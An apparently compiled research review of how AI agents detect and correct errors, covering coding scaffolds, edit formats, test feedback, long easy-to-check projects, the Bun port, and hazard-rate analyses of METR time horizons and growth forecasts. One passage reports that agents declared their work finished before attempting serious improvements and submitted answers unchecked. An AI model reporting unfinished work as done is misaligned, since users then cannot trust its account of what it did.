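The model pretrained on perfect solutions could already detect many of its mistakes. A small detector attached to it identified with 99% accuracy whether a quantity was ready to calculate, although it caught only about 60% of the mistakes the model made. Having the model retry each step the detector flagged raised its score only from 78% to 80%, so in this case detecting errors did little to help the model correct them.

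This seems to conflict with Tsui's finding that about 5,000 examples removed most of Llama 3.1's blind spot. A plausible explanation is that Llama's pretraining data included ordinary web text in which people correct themselves, so fine-tuning could strengthen an ability it already had. The models that Ye and colleagues pretrained on perfect solutions had no corrections in their training data. If so, whether better correction is a small step depends largely on what the model learned in pretraining.

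### Where DeepSeek-R1's self-checking came from

Researchers have debated this question for DeepSeek-R1. Its developers first made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, rewarding correct answers and the right format. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), they reported an "aha moment" during training, when the model began to reconsider what it had already written. They took this as a sign that reinforcement learning had produced the behaviour.

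*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that DeepSeek-V3-Base already wrote phrases such as "wait" and "Aha" when answering 500 maths questions. R1-Zero reflected more often, but its reflections did not necessarily make it more accurate. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) tested models at different stages of pretraining and found that they could already recover from misleading reasoning. In *From Emergence to Control* (2025), a small pretrained Qwen model sometimes reflected unprompted, though much less often than a version trained on the output of a reasoning model.

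Other experiments suggest that reinforcement learning contributes more. *SRPO* (2025) reported that the model rarely checked its work early in reinforcement learning, then reflected and backtracked steadily more as training went on. In *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), reinforcement learning raised the chance that at least one of several attempts was right by 10 to 30 percentage points. The researchers took this as strong evidence that the training did more than reorder answers the model could already give. The evidence is weaker if the number of attempts was small, because making rare correct answers more common would then also raise the score.

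*Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) cites further work on both sides of the question of whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities. Some researchers matched its results by sampling from the original model, which suggests that the model already had the ability. Others found that prolonged training may extend the set of problems a model can solve.

The evidence is fairly strong that reinforcement learning did not create self-checking from nothing. It is weaker on whether the training made the checking more skilful, partly because several of these studies counted reflective phrases, and a model can write "wait" and then repeat its mistake. The third premise is more plausible if training strengthens an ability the model already has than if it must create one, but this also suggests that the same method may do little for abilities that pretraining left out.

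### Beyond arithmetic, mathematics and code

Most of these gains have not been shown to transfer far. The loops for addition and multiplication made networks better at those tasks. Lee and colleagues also succeeded with mazes and copying text, but they trained a separate network for each task.

Even within code, transfer was incomplete. Shin and colleagues taught a model 119 individual text-processing commands, then trained it on sequences it had built from some of them. It got 88% of new sequences right when all their commands had appeared in the training sequences. Its accuracy fell to 73% when one command had not, and to 46% when none had, although it had practised every command separately.

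Their clearest success outside these fields was in answering questions that take several steps of reading, such as when the person who issued a particular proclamation died. Models with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters all improved when trained on answers they had built up step by step, but made little progress when trained on their direct answers. The smallest model gained least. At first, only 45% of its step-by-step answers were right, compared with 65% for the largest.

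However, people had already divided each question into steps, and the passages contained the answers. An agent planning a month of office work would have to divide the work into steps on its own. Lee and colleagues add that their loop needs problems arranged by difficulty, which is easy when difficulty means the number of digits. They consider it an open question how to define difficulty for real mathematics and ordinary language.

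## What editing tools and tests add

The self-training loops for arithmetic relied on built-in checks, such as solving a sum again with its numbers swapped. Programmers have had general-purpose checks for decades. Compilers reject code that breaks a language's rules, and tests run a program and check its results against the correct ones. A coding agent can use both after every change, so programming is probably the best place to see how much autonomy an AI could gain from better correction.

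### One pass through the loop

Suppose an agent has to fix a shop's program that reads "03/04" as 4 March instead of 3 April. The agent opens the file, finds the line that splits up the date, and writes an edit that quotes the old line and gives a new one. Ordinary software finds the old line and replaces it, or rejects the edit if the line isn't there. The agent then runs the tests. One fails, and its output shows that the program still returned 4 March instead of 3 April, so the agent keeps editing the code and rerunning the tests until they pass.

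| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Editor looks for the quoted line | A misremembered or outdated line | A bad change to the right line |
| Syntax checker | A missing bracket, broken indentation | Valid code that does the wrong thing |
| Compiler | A misspelled name, text where the program needs a number | Day and month in the wrong order |
| Tests | Wrong results in the cases they cover | Wrong results in all other cases |

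The agent has to correct its text after each rejection, and this gets harder further down the table. After a rejected edit, it only has to copy a line accurately, but after a failed test it has to work out which of its assumptions about the program was wrong. If the only test date is 5 May, a program that swaps the day and month still passes, and the agent gets no sign of the mistake.

Coding agents can usually also restore an earlier version of their files, but undoing work doesn't correct the thinking behind it. In 35 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, returning the agent to its state just before the mistake would have been enough. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

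### An editor that rejects broken code

In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) measured how much an editing tool helps when the model stays the same. They gave GPT-4 Turbo 300 problems that users had reported in popular Python packages. In one version, the agent could edit files only with general-purpose system commands, so it had to rewrite a whole file or use an awkward search-and-replace command. A second version had an editor that replaced a chosen range of lines and showed the result. In the third, the editor also checked the syntax, discarded any edit that introduced a serious error, and told the agent why.

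| Editing tool | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| System commands only | 10.3% |
| Editor | 15.0% |
| Editor that rejects invalid syntax | 18.0% |

The syntax check accounts for only nine of the 300 problems, so part of that gain could be luck. The whole improvement, from 31 problems to 54, is too large to be just luck. But some tools made the agent worse. With a search tool that showed one result at a time, as many text editors made for people do, it solved 12.0%, compared with 15.7% with no special search tool. It tended to look through every result until it used up its budget or context window.

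On a larger set of 2,294 problems, the agent made at least one failed edit in 51.7% of its runs. Its edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time once the first attempt had failed. These two rates imply that about 22% of first attempts failed. The drop may mean that a record of failure made the model more likely to fail again, as in the running-sum experiments, or just that the edits that fail at first tend to be harder.

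Yang and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o, classify the causes of the failed runs on the smaller set. It attributed 23.4% to chains of failed edits and 52.0% to solutions that were wrong or too narrow. If a perfect editor had prevented all those chains, and the affected runs had then succeeded as often as the rest, the agent's score would have risen from 18% to only about 22%. So even in 2024, problems other than editing caused most of this agent's failures.

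### Edits that go wrong without an error message

Some agents tell the software where to make a change by giving line numbers, some by naming a function, and others by quoting the code they want to replace. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested these formats on 640 edits to real Python files, without using a language model. Althoubi set the correct result of each edit in advance, then altered the file slightly, as might happen after an agent reads it but before its edit arrives.

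When the file had shifted by one line, edits by line number corrupted 99.1% of files without an error message. Edits by function name changed the wrong function 12.7% of the time even when the file hadn't changed, because some files contained two functions with the same name. Edits that quoted the old code never changed the wrong place, as long as the software rejected any quotation that was missing or ambiguous.

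But strict matching rejects many good edits. After the files had changed, exact quotation succeeded only 17.6% of the time. Approximate matching raised this to 97.7% but put 2.3% of edits in the wrong place. For edits with two or more parts, approximate matching made silent mistakes 39% of the time. An agent can usually recover from a rejection by reading the file again, whereas silent damage may go unnoticed for many steps. Althoubi notes that tests may not reveal the damage, because tests that don't run the corrupted code can still pass.

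Developers seem to have reached similar conclusions by trial and error. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) reports that several teams that built coding agents independently settled on exact quotation. *To Diff or Not to Diff?* (2026) found that models had trouble producing correct line numbers even when the lines of code they were given were numbered. In *Diff-XYZ* (2025), quoting and replacing worked best overall for larger models, while smaller open models struggled with every format.

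### Experiments that changed only the edit format

Security researcher Can Bölük (2026) reported a much larger effect in *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon*. He took files from React, a widely used JavaScript library, and put a small bug in each, such as a reversed true-or-false value. He told the model in plain English what was wrong and where. He tested 16 models with three edit formats on 180 tasks, with three runs each.

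The first format was a patch, a strict list of changes like the one OpenAI's Codex uses. The second was exact quotation. The third, which he invented, tags every line the model reads with two or three characters computed from the line's contents. The model refers to lines by these tags. If a line has changed since the model read it, the tag no longer matches and the software rejects the edit.

Grok Code Fast 1, a model from xAI, scored 6.7% with patches and 68.3% with tags. It could evidently fix most of the bugs but couldn't write the fixes in the required patch format, so a small change let it use an ability it already had. The weakest models gained most, while Gemini 3 Flash reached 78.3% with tags, only 5 points above its best result with another format. Patches were the worst format for nearly every model, so most of Grok's gain came from dropping a format that few developers would have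 chosen for it.

Bölük maintains the scaffold he tested, and his tasks required little besides editing. In *Hashline vs Replace*, the blogger nwyin tried to reproduce the advantage of tags over quotation with three models, using 20 tasks in each of three programming languages. These are the averages across the languages.

| Model | Quotation | Tags |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90% | 82% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 87% | 87% |
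| GPT-4.1 mini | 62% | 58% |

The formats differed by at most five tasks out of 60, so neither is clearly better. nwyin suspected that Bölük's scaffold had also helped by showing models their errors so they could retry. The replication left out the patch format, so it isn't evidence against Grok's tenfold gain.

It also looked at the 20 quotation-based edits that failed. In about 11, the model had quoted code that didn't exist, and in about eight it had copied line numbers into the quotation. Only one failed because of spacing, so software that tolerates small errors would have fixed hardly any of them.

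*SWE-Edit* (2026) tested editing tools on complete software problems. Its scaffold used one model to find the relevant code and another to make the edits, so the main model only had to decide what to change. This raised the success rate by 2.1 percentage points and cut costs by 17.9%. Training a small model specifically to edit raised the share of its edits that worked by 12.5 points. Better editing still helps, but it can now add much less than it could when a syntax check and a decent editor nearly doubled an agent's score.

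### What test results add

*LongCLI-Bench* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used longer tasks. Its 20 tasks were selected from more than 1,000 university assignments and real projects, leaving out those an agent could already do easily. The average task involved over 15,000 lines of code and would take an expert more than 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours. To pass, an agent had to meet every new requirement without breaking anything that had worked before.

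Some agents got three rounds at each task. After a round, the agent received the test results and tried to improve its work. In other trials, agents made three separate attempts without feedback, or a person gave them a plan that contained no code.

| Conditions | GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 15.0% | 16.7% |
| At least one success in three separate attempts | 20.0% | 25.0% |
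| Three rounds with test results | 40.0% | 55.0% |
| One attempt with a human plan | 41.7% | 58.3% |
| Human plan, plus advice on request | 50.0% | 61.7% |

With self-correction, the pass rate more than doubled for one model and more than tripled for the other, though the abstract calls these gains "marginal". The second row shows that extra attempts explain only a small part of the increase. Most of it came from information about what was wrong, as it had for GPT-4 in the tests by Huang and colleagues.

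The plan helped slightly more than the test results did and took less than half the time. Many of these failures therefore came from poor planning, which an agent can avoid at the start or fix later, though fixing it takes longer.

Late repairs sometimes broke old functions that had been working. Between the second and third rounds, the share of tasks on which all the old functions still worked fell from 95% to 90% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 85% to 80% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but rose from 95% to 100% for GPT-5.3-Codex. Each change amounts to one task out of 20, so the results show that late rounds can introduce new faults but give little evidence of how often this happens.

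Feng and colleagues also scored how much of each task an agent had completed. Many runs ended with less than 30% of the new requirements met, which they took as a sign that the start was particularly hard. A constant risk of failure throughout the task would produce much the same pattern. With such a constant risk, if 20% of runs finish, 38% should stop before the 30% mark, and 38.3% of Claude Opus 4.6's runs did. For the weaker DeepSeek-V3.1, the same calculation gives about 47%, but 65% of its runs stopped that early, so that agent did have extra trouble at the start.

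Simple coding slips were rarely the cause of the 50 failed runs that the researchers read themselves. Agents often made a superficial change, got the same error, and repeated this until they ran out of steps. Others rewrote correct code when the fault was in the computer's setup. The tests had shown that something was wrong, but these agents misidentified the cause.

### Who writes the tests

In that experiment, the agents received results from the same tests that decided their score. *ExecCritic* (2026) describes such reference tests as privileged feedback that an agent wouldn't have in normal use. They also take a lot of work to prepare. Feng and colleagues spent an average of 40 hours preparing each task, including its instructions, reference solution and tests, which is more than twice as long as an expert would need to complete the task.

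Agents can write their own tests, but code based on a misunderstanding will pass a test based on the same misunderstanding. If an agent wrongly assumes that a shop writes the month first, it will read 03/04 as 4 March in both the code and the test. The same problem of shared errors limits majority voting.

*SWE Atlas* (2026) measured how well models write tests, partly by breaking the code on purpose and checking whether the tests failed. Better models wrote fewer tests but aimed them at specific gaps, and their tests caught more of the right failures. A long period of test writing isn't a good sign either. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) found that agents spread their test writing over a larger part of the run on problems they failed to solve.

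A simpler kind of check needs no tests. Before an agent's command runs, software can confirm that the program it names exists and that the command is well formed. Althoubi tried this on 9,930 commands, most of them deliberately corrupted. These two checks caught half of the invalid commands and never rejected a valid one. Adding a check on each command's options raised the share caught to 95.8%, but also flagged 10% of the valid commands. All of these checks only assess whether a command can run, so they can still let through a valid command that deletes the wrong folder.

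### Months of work on tasks that are easy to check

The largest reported gains come from tasks on which agents can easily check their own progress. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a 2026 post by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, describes two software projects that he estimated would take 3 to 30 person-years. He ran agents on both with a scaffold he had written, and judged that they completed 3 to 12 months of useful work on each. In one project, the agents' program approached or beat a large commercial program in some respects but had bugs and lacked some features. In the other, he expected the result to be impressive but mostly worse than the best free alternative.

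Greenblatt attributes the results to a loop like the one above, run for much longer. The agents first build a set of tests, then keep changing the program to do better on them. Several agents can write tests separately and improve them as they go. Agents still get confused and make bad decisions, but the tests provide "some correcting factor", so most mistakes aren't fatal.

He estimates that on such tasks that also require few new ideas, the 50% time horizon is about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. He had expected a factor of about four, and now considers a factor of more than 100 plausible. On typical internal work at AI companies, he thinks the horizon is only a third to a half as long as on METR's tasks. If he is right, the same models' horizons are roughly 40 to 60 times as long on the first kind of work as on the second, in large part because the first is easier to check.

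This is the best support so far for the view that correction can release a lot of ability that models already have. It also suggests that the agent must be able to check its own work. Greenblatt compares these tasks with ones that a developer can check during training but an agent can't easily check while working. He thinks performance drops much more between those two groups than between the second group and tasks that are hard for anyone to check.

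His evidence is informal. He chose the projects, hasn't said what they were, and judged the results himself. He spent one to two hours writing guidance at the start, reminded the agents of their priorities, and nudged them to continue when they stopped too soon. He expected the horizon at 90% success to be more like hours or days, even at the end of 2026.

Tests didn't compensate for the agents' poor judgement. The agents chose the wrong priorities, declared themselves finished before trying serious improvements, and wrote low-quality code. Greenblatt also gave them an AI research task, improving something that experts had already tuned well, and they made between a few days' and just over a week's worth of progress. They had a reliable measure of success, but few good ideas and little sense of which to pursue, so they spent most of their time on small adjustments.

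Even so, these observations helped persuade him to raise his probability that AI will fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. He raised it partly because he thinks recovery from errors makes each further doubling of the horizon easier. He doesn't expect strength on easily checked tasks to be enough by itself for full automation, since much AI research depends on expensive experiments or on judgement.

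### The Bun port

Greenblatt found agents especially good at reproducing existing software. The best-documented public example is the move of Bun, a program that runs and packages JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun's creator, Sumner (2026), described the move in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*. He did much of the work with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

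The Zig version of Bun had 535,496 lines of code. The forum thread *rewriting bun in rust* quotes an estimate that a small team would have needed a full year to rewrite it. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, 64 copies of Claude working in parallel produced the Rust code in about two days. Each change went through two reviews meant to find faults. None of the code compiled at first, and Claude then spent about 12 hours fixing compiler errors, which at one point numbered more than 16,000.

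Two reviews of every change still left a program that couldn't run, and the compiler then exposed errors that the reviewers had missed or couldn't see. Sumner called compiler errors "a better feedback loop than a style guide." Rust suits this method because its compiler rejects many memory mistakes that Zig programmers have to avoid by discipline.

A program that compiles may still behave wrongly, so the team used Bun's existing tests to check the new version. People had written these tests in TypeScript, which was neither the old version's language nor the new one's, so they worked on both. Sumner also changed the program's behaviour as little as possible, so the team could answer most questions about what the new version should do by checking the old one. After adopting the Rust version, the team ran 11 rounds of security review with another Claude product and began testing the program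 continuously with automatically generated inputs.

Sumner wrote that Anthropic's own coding tool, Claude Code, had used the Rust version since June and that hardly anyone had noticed. Willison (2026), an independent programmer, found evidence of the Rust version in his copy of Claude Code. Its use in a real product makes the port much stronger evidence than a demonstration nobody depends on. But few projects start with a complete working example of the result, a large set of tests that still apply, and an expert who knows the program well enough to organise the work.

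### How much training a tool is worth

Results on different benchmarks are hard to compare, because a five-point gain on one may be a bigger improvement than a twenty-point gain on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is how many times more computing power a developer would have to use in training to get the same improvement without the tool.

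Suppose each tenfold increase in training compute adds 10 points to a model's score, and a new tool adds 7. The tool's compute-equivalent gain is then 10^0.7, or about 5, meaning that it raises the score as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would. Davidson and colleagues reviewed published results for tool use, prompting, scaffolds, choosing among several answers, and generating training data. They found that most of these techniques improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. When a technique required fine-tuning, the fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

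These figures support part of the third premise, since they suggest that cheap additions can match the gains from very expensive training. But each gain applies to particular tasks, and expressing it as equivalent training compute exaggerates it when more training helps little. If a tenfold increase in compute added only 2 points, the same 7-point tool would be worth more than 3,000 times the compute. The estimates also date from 2023, and developers have since trained models to work through problems and use tools, so today's models probably already include some of these gains.

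Some people think the underlying model explains nearly everything an agent can do, and that scaffolds add little. The recent tests of edit formats fit that view. In nwyin's results, the best and worst models were 28 points apart when both used quotation, while changing the format never moved a model's average by more than about 8 points. The tools also need a capable model. Yang and colleagues tried their scaffold with Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder and found the results too poor to pursue.

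Test results fit that view less well. On Feng and colleagues' tasks, three successive OpenAI coding models scored between 10% and 15% in a single attempt, but the newest reached 40% when given test results. Here, information about mistakes raised scores far more than two model updates did.

Greenblatt takes a position in between. He thinks better scaffolds matter increasingly for very large tasks, roughly those that would take up at least a third of what a model can read at once, and might make a moderately big difference on METR's tasks. But he attributes most of the gap between METR's tasks and his own projects to the tasks themselves, and believes that the models' own limits hold agents back on the METR tasks that remain unsolved.

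## What success on longer tasks shows about recovery

Greenblatt expects recovery from errors to make each further doubling of the time horizon easier. Most agent results record only whether a run succeeded, not how often the agent went wrong and recovered. Several researchers have therefore tried to infer recovery from how quickly success rates fall as tasks get longer. They use survival analysis, the branch of statistics for studying how long patients live or machines last.

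Its main quantity is the hazard rate, which here means the chance that an agent fails in the next stretch of a task, given that it hasn't failed so far. If the agent makes fatal mistakes at a steady rate and never repairs one, the hazard rate is constant, and the chance of success halves each time the task gets longer by a certain fixed amount. If the agent repairs some of its mistakes, the chance of success should fall more slowly.

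But a constant hazard rate doesn't show that an agent never recovers. Recovery may increase the number of steps over which the chance of success halves without changing the shape of the curve. In the three-state model of Wang and colleagues, when recovery is five times as likely as failure, the chance of success halves about every 150 steps after the first few, so the hazard rate is low but constant. For it to fall during a task, something has to improve as the work goes on. For example, the agent might build up a set of tests that catches more of its later mistakes.

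### Ord's half-life

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) applied the constant-hazard model to the 170 tasks, mostly in software and research, that METR first used to measure time horizons. The model fitted about as well as METR's curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. That number is the agent's half-life, which is the same as its 50% time horizon.

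Ord used the model to explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice to complete a two-day task. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's, and about a 3% chance of getting through a five-day week.

The 80% horizon should be about a third as long as the 50% horizon, as with the formula for step accuracy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's first study, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so its 80% horizon should have been about 19 minutes. METR estimated 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. The predicted horizon at 99% success is less than a minute.

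Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed. That would support the first premise, that small errors accumulate. He also suggested that current agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. The fit is weaker evidence for this, because an agent that recovers at a steady rate would also have a constant hazard rate.

The people METR had tested on the same kinds of task followed a different curve. They succeeded at about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. With a constant hazard rate, they would have succeeded at only about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded at more than 20%. Ord thought people might be better at correcting failed subtasks, though he also pointed out that the curve combined people of different ability. METR's payment scheme may also have contributed, because it gave people a reason to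 guess or give up and move on to another task. Such failures can happen on short tasks as well as long ones, which flattens the curve even without error correction.

### A hazard rate that seemed to fall

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds a second number, the shape k. If t is the length of the task and h is the 50% horizon, the formula is:

success rate = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

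When k is 1, this is Ord's model. The hazard rate falls as the task goes on if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton estimated k at about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. He read the difference as a sign that people are better at correcting errors.

The following table shows what these shapes would mean for agents that all have a 50% horizon of eight hours.

| Task length | k = 1 | k = 0.6 | k = 0.37 |
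|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% | 82% | 73% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| 64 hours | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

A low k raises the success rate on long tasks but lowers it on short ones. The horizon at 99% success would be about seven minutes for the agent with a k of 1, but only 25 seconds for the one with a k of 0.6.

Hamilton's results changed Ord's mind. In February 2026, Ord wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate after all. He was persuaded because k was below 1 for every model, by more than chance would explain. The better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits better.

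Ord also noticed that k had hardly changed as models improved. Nearly all the progress had come from a lower hazard rate at every point in a task. If k measured recovery, models would have become far more capable without recovering much better. Claude Opus 4.5 also puzzled him because it had an excellent 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon. A k closer to that of humans would have explained this, but the model's estimated k was similar to other agents'.

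METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull curve, but the two give very different predictions for very short and very long tasks. Ord noted that the Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of METR's figure. He slightly favoured the Weibull curve, but concluded that nobody knows how long agents can work at the level of reliability that much useful work requires.

### Easy tasks mixed with hard ones

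Each task in METR's collection has only one length, so the curve compares short tasks with different, longer tasks. Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy for an agent, with a half-life of 32 hours, and the other half are hard, with a half-life of two hours. Suppose also that the agent never recovers from a mistake and that its hazard rate is constant within each task.

| Task length | Straightforward tasks | Awkward tasks | Average |
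|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 96% | 50% | 73% |
| 8 hours | 84% | 6% | 45% |
| 16 hours | 71% | 0.4% | 36% |
| 32 hours | 50% | practically 0 | 25% |

If the overall hazard rate were constant, 45% success at 8 hours would mean about 20% at 16 hours. The average success rate at 16 hours is 36%, so the hazard rate seems to fall. It seems to fall because the agent fails nearly all the awkward tasks by that length, and most of its remaining successes are on the straightforward ones.

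Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that any Weibull curve with a k below 1 could come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard rate, or even from tasks in which the hazard rate rises. Hamilton's figures and most of METR's curves therefore can't show that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works.

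*Jacob Hilton's Shortform* offers an explanation of the curve that doesn't involve small errors accumulating. Hilton, who works at the AI safety research group ARC, supposed that an agent fails a task if it can't do the hardest part, and that a longer task is more likely to contain a very hard part. In his model, the task and the agent each draw a number of random values, and the agent succeeds if it has the highest one. If the task's number of draws is proportional to its length, an agent with horizon h succeeds at tasks of length t at a rate of h/(h + t). It would then succeed at a third of tasks twice as long as its horizon, compared with a quarter in Ord's model.

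This is METR's curve with its slope fixed at 1. When Hilton fitted the slope for 14 AI models, he got values fairly close to 1, from 0.71 to 1.13. Better correction would do little for an agent that fails for this reason. Hilton thinks the truth is probably a combination of both explanations, because his model leaves out failures on easy parts and Ord's leaves out recovery from small errors. He expects METR's data to be too noisy to fit a combined model any time soon.

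### Running the same task twice

Zhao proposed using METR's repeated runs of most tasks to separate what happens within a task from differences between tasks. For the agent in the last table, the chance of succeeding twice in a row at an eight-hour task is 84% × 84%, or 71%, if the task is straightforward, and about 0.4% if it is awkward. The average is 36%, the same as its chance of succeeding once at a 16-hour task.

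The two figures match because running a task twice doubles the agent's total exposure to failure, and so does running a task twice as long if the hazard rate is constant. This holds however easy or hard the tasks are. If the hazard rate rises during a task, a task less than twice as long is enough to double the exposure, and if the rate falls, the task has to be more than twice as long.

In one analysis, Zhao estimated that GPT-5 was about as likely to succeed once at a 74-minute task as to succeed twice at a one-hour task, a factor of about 1.23 in task length. A constant hazard rate would predict two hours rather than 74 minutes, which suggests that the hazard rate rises.

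Zhao applied the test to both public releases of METR's data and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard rate in any model. The following table counts the leading models (those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes) whose entire 95% confidence interval indicated a rising hazard rate.

| Runs compared | First release | Second release |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
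| Only pairs started at different times | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks that people had completed and timed | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

The second row guards against faults, such as a server problem, that could affect a whole batch of runs and make their results agree for reasons unrelated to the task. The third row leaves out tasks whose length METR had only estimated. Without those tasks, the evidence in the second release disappears, and Zhao couldn't establish why. The releases also share 155 tasks, so they aren't independent confirmation of each other.

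The test assumes that runs of a task are independent, that short and long tasks have the same mix of difficulty, and that METR didn't rerun hard tasks more often than easy ones. Nobody can check these assumptions from the results alone. Reading the result as a rising hazard rate also assumes that a four-hour task is like the first four hours of an eight-hour one. If it isn't, the pattern may only mean that tasks get harder for agents faster than they get longer for people. Zhao writes that METR's data fit both readings. The paper is recent and has one author, and AI assistants did much of the derivation, though Zhao checked it. But the arithmetic in the table is enough to show that a mixture of tasks can look like a falling hazard rate.

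Repeated runs also give evidence about why agents fail. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian in which all of a model's runs at a task had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. If agents failed mainly through random slips, they would more often succeed on one run and fail on the next. The high agreement suggests that many failures come from something a model can't do or consistently misunderstands, which counts against the first premise. It also means that another attempt will often not help.

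### What agents did in failed runs

METR has also studied recovery more directly, by reading what agents did. Its researchers sampled 31 failed runs by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, and sorted them by cause. More than a third of GPT-4's failures came from repeating an action that had already failed, compared with only two of o1's.

In one run, a version of GPT-4 put a backslash in the wrong place in a Python file, tried many times to fix the resulting error, and gave up. On a similar task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet also put code in the wrong place, and its first repairs produced indentation errors and duplicated functions. But it then changed its approach and rewrote the whole file, which worked.

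Half of o1's failures, compared with a quarter of GPT-4's, came from stopping too early, often by submitting an answer without checking it. An agent that doesn't check its answer can't find and fix its mistakes. The researchers also found that agents still struggled without feedback on whether their solution was right, and Rahman and colleagues later found the same with newer models.

The samples are small, and o1's failures were probably on harder tasks, because it could do more of the easy ones. A sample of failures also leaves out every run in which the agent recovered from its mistakes and succeeded. Even so, the change is large enough to suggest that recovery improved between these models, while Hamilton's estimate of k stayed about the same. The three-state model would predict this, since better recovery lowers the hazard rate throughout a task without changing its shape. The steady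 k is therefore poor evidence that models have stopped getting better at recovery.

### From recovery to tasks of any length

If an agent always noticed and repaired its mistakes before they did lasting damage, and could do every part of the work, no task would be too long for it, so its time horizon would be infinite. A horizon that doubles at a steady pace never becomes infinite, so if such an agent arrives, the horizon must at some point grow faster than that. Forecasters call this superexponential growth.

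A small change in how long each doubling takes makes an enormous difference. Suppose an agent has an eight-hour horizon and the next doubling takes four months.

| Time for each later doubling | Horizon of 1 working year | Horizon of 1,000 working years | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the last | 32 months | 72 months | never |
| 10% less than the last | 23 months | 34 months | 40 months |
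| 20% less than the last | 17 months | just under 20 months | 20 months |

In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt argues that sufficient generality and error recovery would produce this acceleration. He thinks it has already begun for software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, because agents need less general ability to spot their mistakes there. But his estimate of the horizon on such tasks in March 2026 ranged from one month to several years, which makes it hard to calculate a growth rate. Agents may also have a large but fixed advantage on these tasks, which would lengthen the horizon without making later doublings faster.

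The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, bases its version on the general skills that long tasks require. It argues that an agent needs more new skills to go from one-second tasks to one-day tasks than from one-year tasks to 100,000-year tasks. One of its forecasters explained that a ten-hour programming job often takes more planning, more investigation of subtle bugs and more consistent error correction than a one-hour job. But someone who could already make steady progress for a million years would need hardly any new skills to continue for ten million.

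This comes closer than any other prominent forecast to claiming that correction could unlock the rest. Perfect recovery would remove the limit, but that alone is not enough to support the argument. In the three-state model, halving the rate at which mistakes become permanent roughly doubles the horizon, whether that horizon is an hour or a year, so later doublings come faster only if each halving is easier than the one before.

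With majority voting, each extra pair of votes multiplies the horizon by about the same factor. If developers could double the number of votes per step every year, the horizon would therefore grow superexponentially until shared misunderstandings or irreversible actions stopped it.

The forecasts depend heavily on how strong the effect is. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has a setting for how much harder or easier each doubling is than the last. In a note on the limits of time horizons published by METR (2026), one of the original study's main authors accepted that an AGI would probably have an infinite horizon. But he pointed out that there is little data on how fast horizons would accelerate, and that this setting alone can move the arrival of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2050. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026),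 a researcher objected to that sensitivity and offered a model with eight settings instead of 33.

### Objections to the forecast

The forum post *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential?* objects that the argument from an infinite horizon may assume what it sets out to prove. If superintelligence requires superexponential growth, that may only mean that developers won't reach it on the present course. A superintelligence might also have a finite horizon, such as a million years. A participant in the discussion under Hilton's posts added that nothing complex is perfectly reliable. A system that succeeds at 99% of million-year tasks would presumably succeed at a smaller share of ten-million-year tasks, even if each were just ten of the shorter tasks in a row.

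The forum post also questions whether weeks of work on a benchmark can be joined into years of real work. Employers use week-long trials to choose people for jobs that last years, because a person's performance in the trial predicts their performance in the job. Agents can already pass many such trials without being able to do the jobs. The post still calls superexponential growth fairly plausible, especially for research inside AI companies, where projects are probably short and easy to divide.

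Hilton objects to inferring acceleration from the measurements themselves. He thinks forecasters should give no more than about 5% weight to a superexponential curve fitted to METR's data. Growth did speed up when reasoning models arrived, but he thinks this was temporary. Developers had been spending little on reinforcement learning and could raise that spending quickly, but they can't keep doing so once it matches the cost of the rest of training. There are also few data points, and many come from closely related models.

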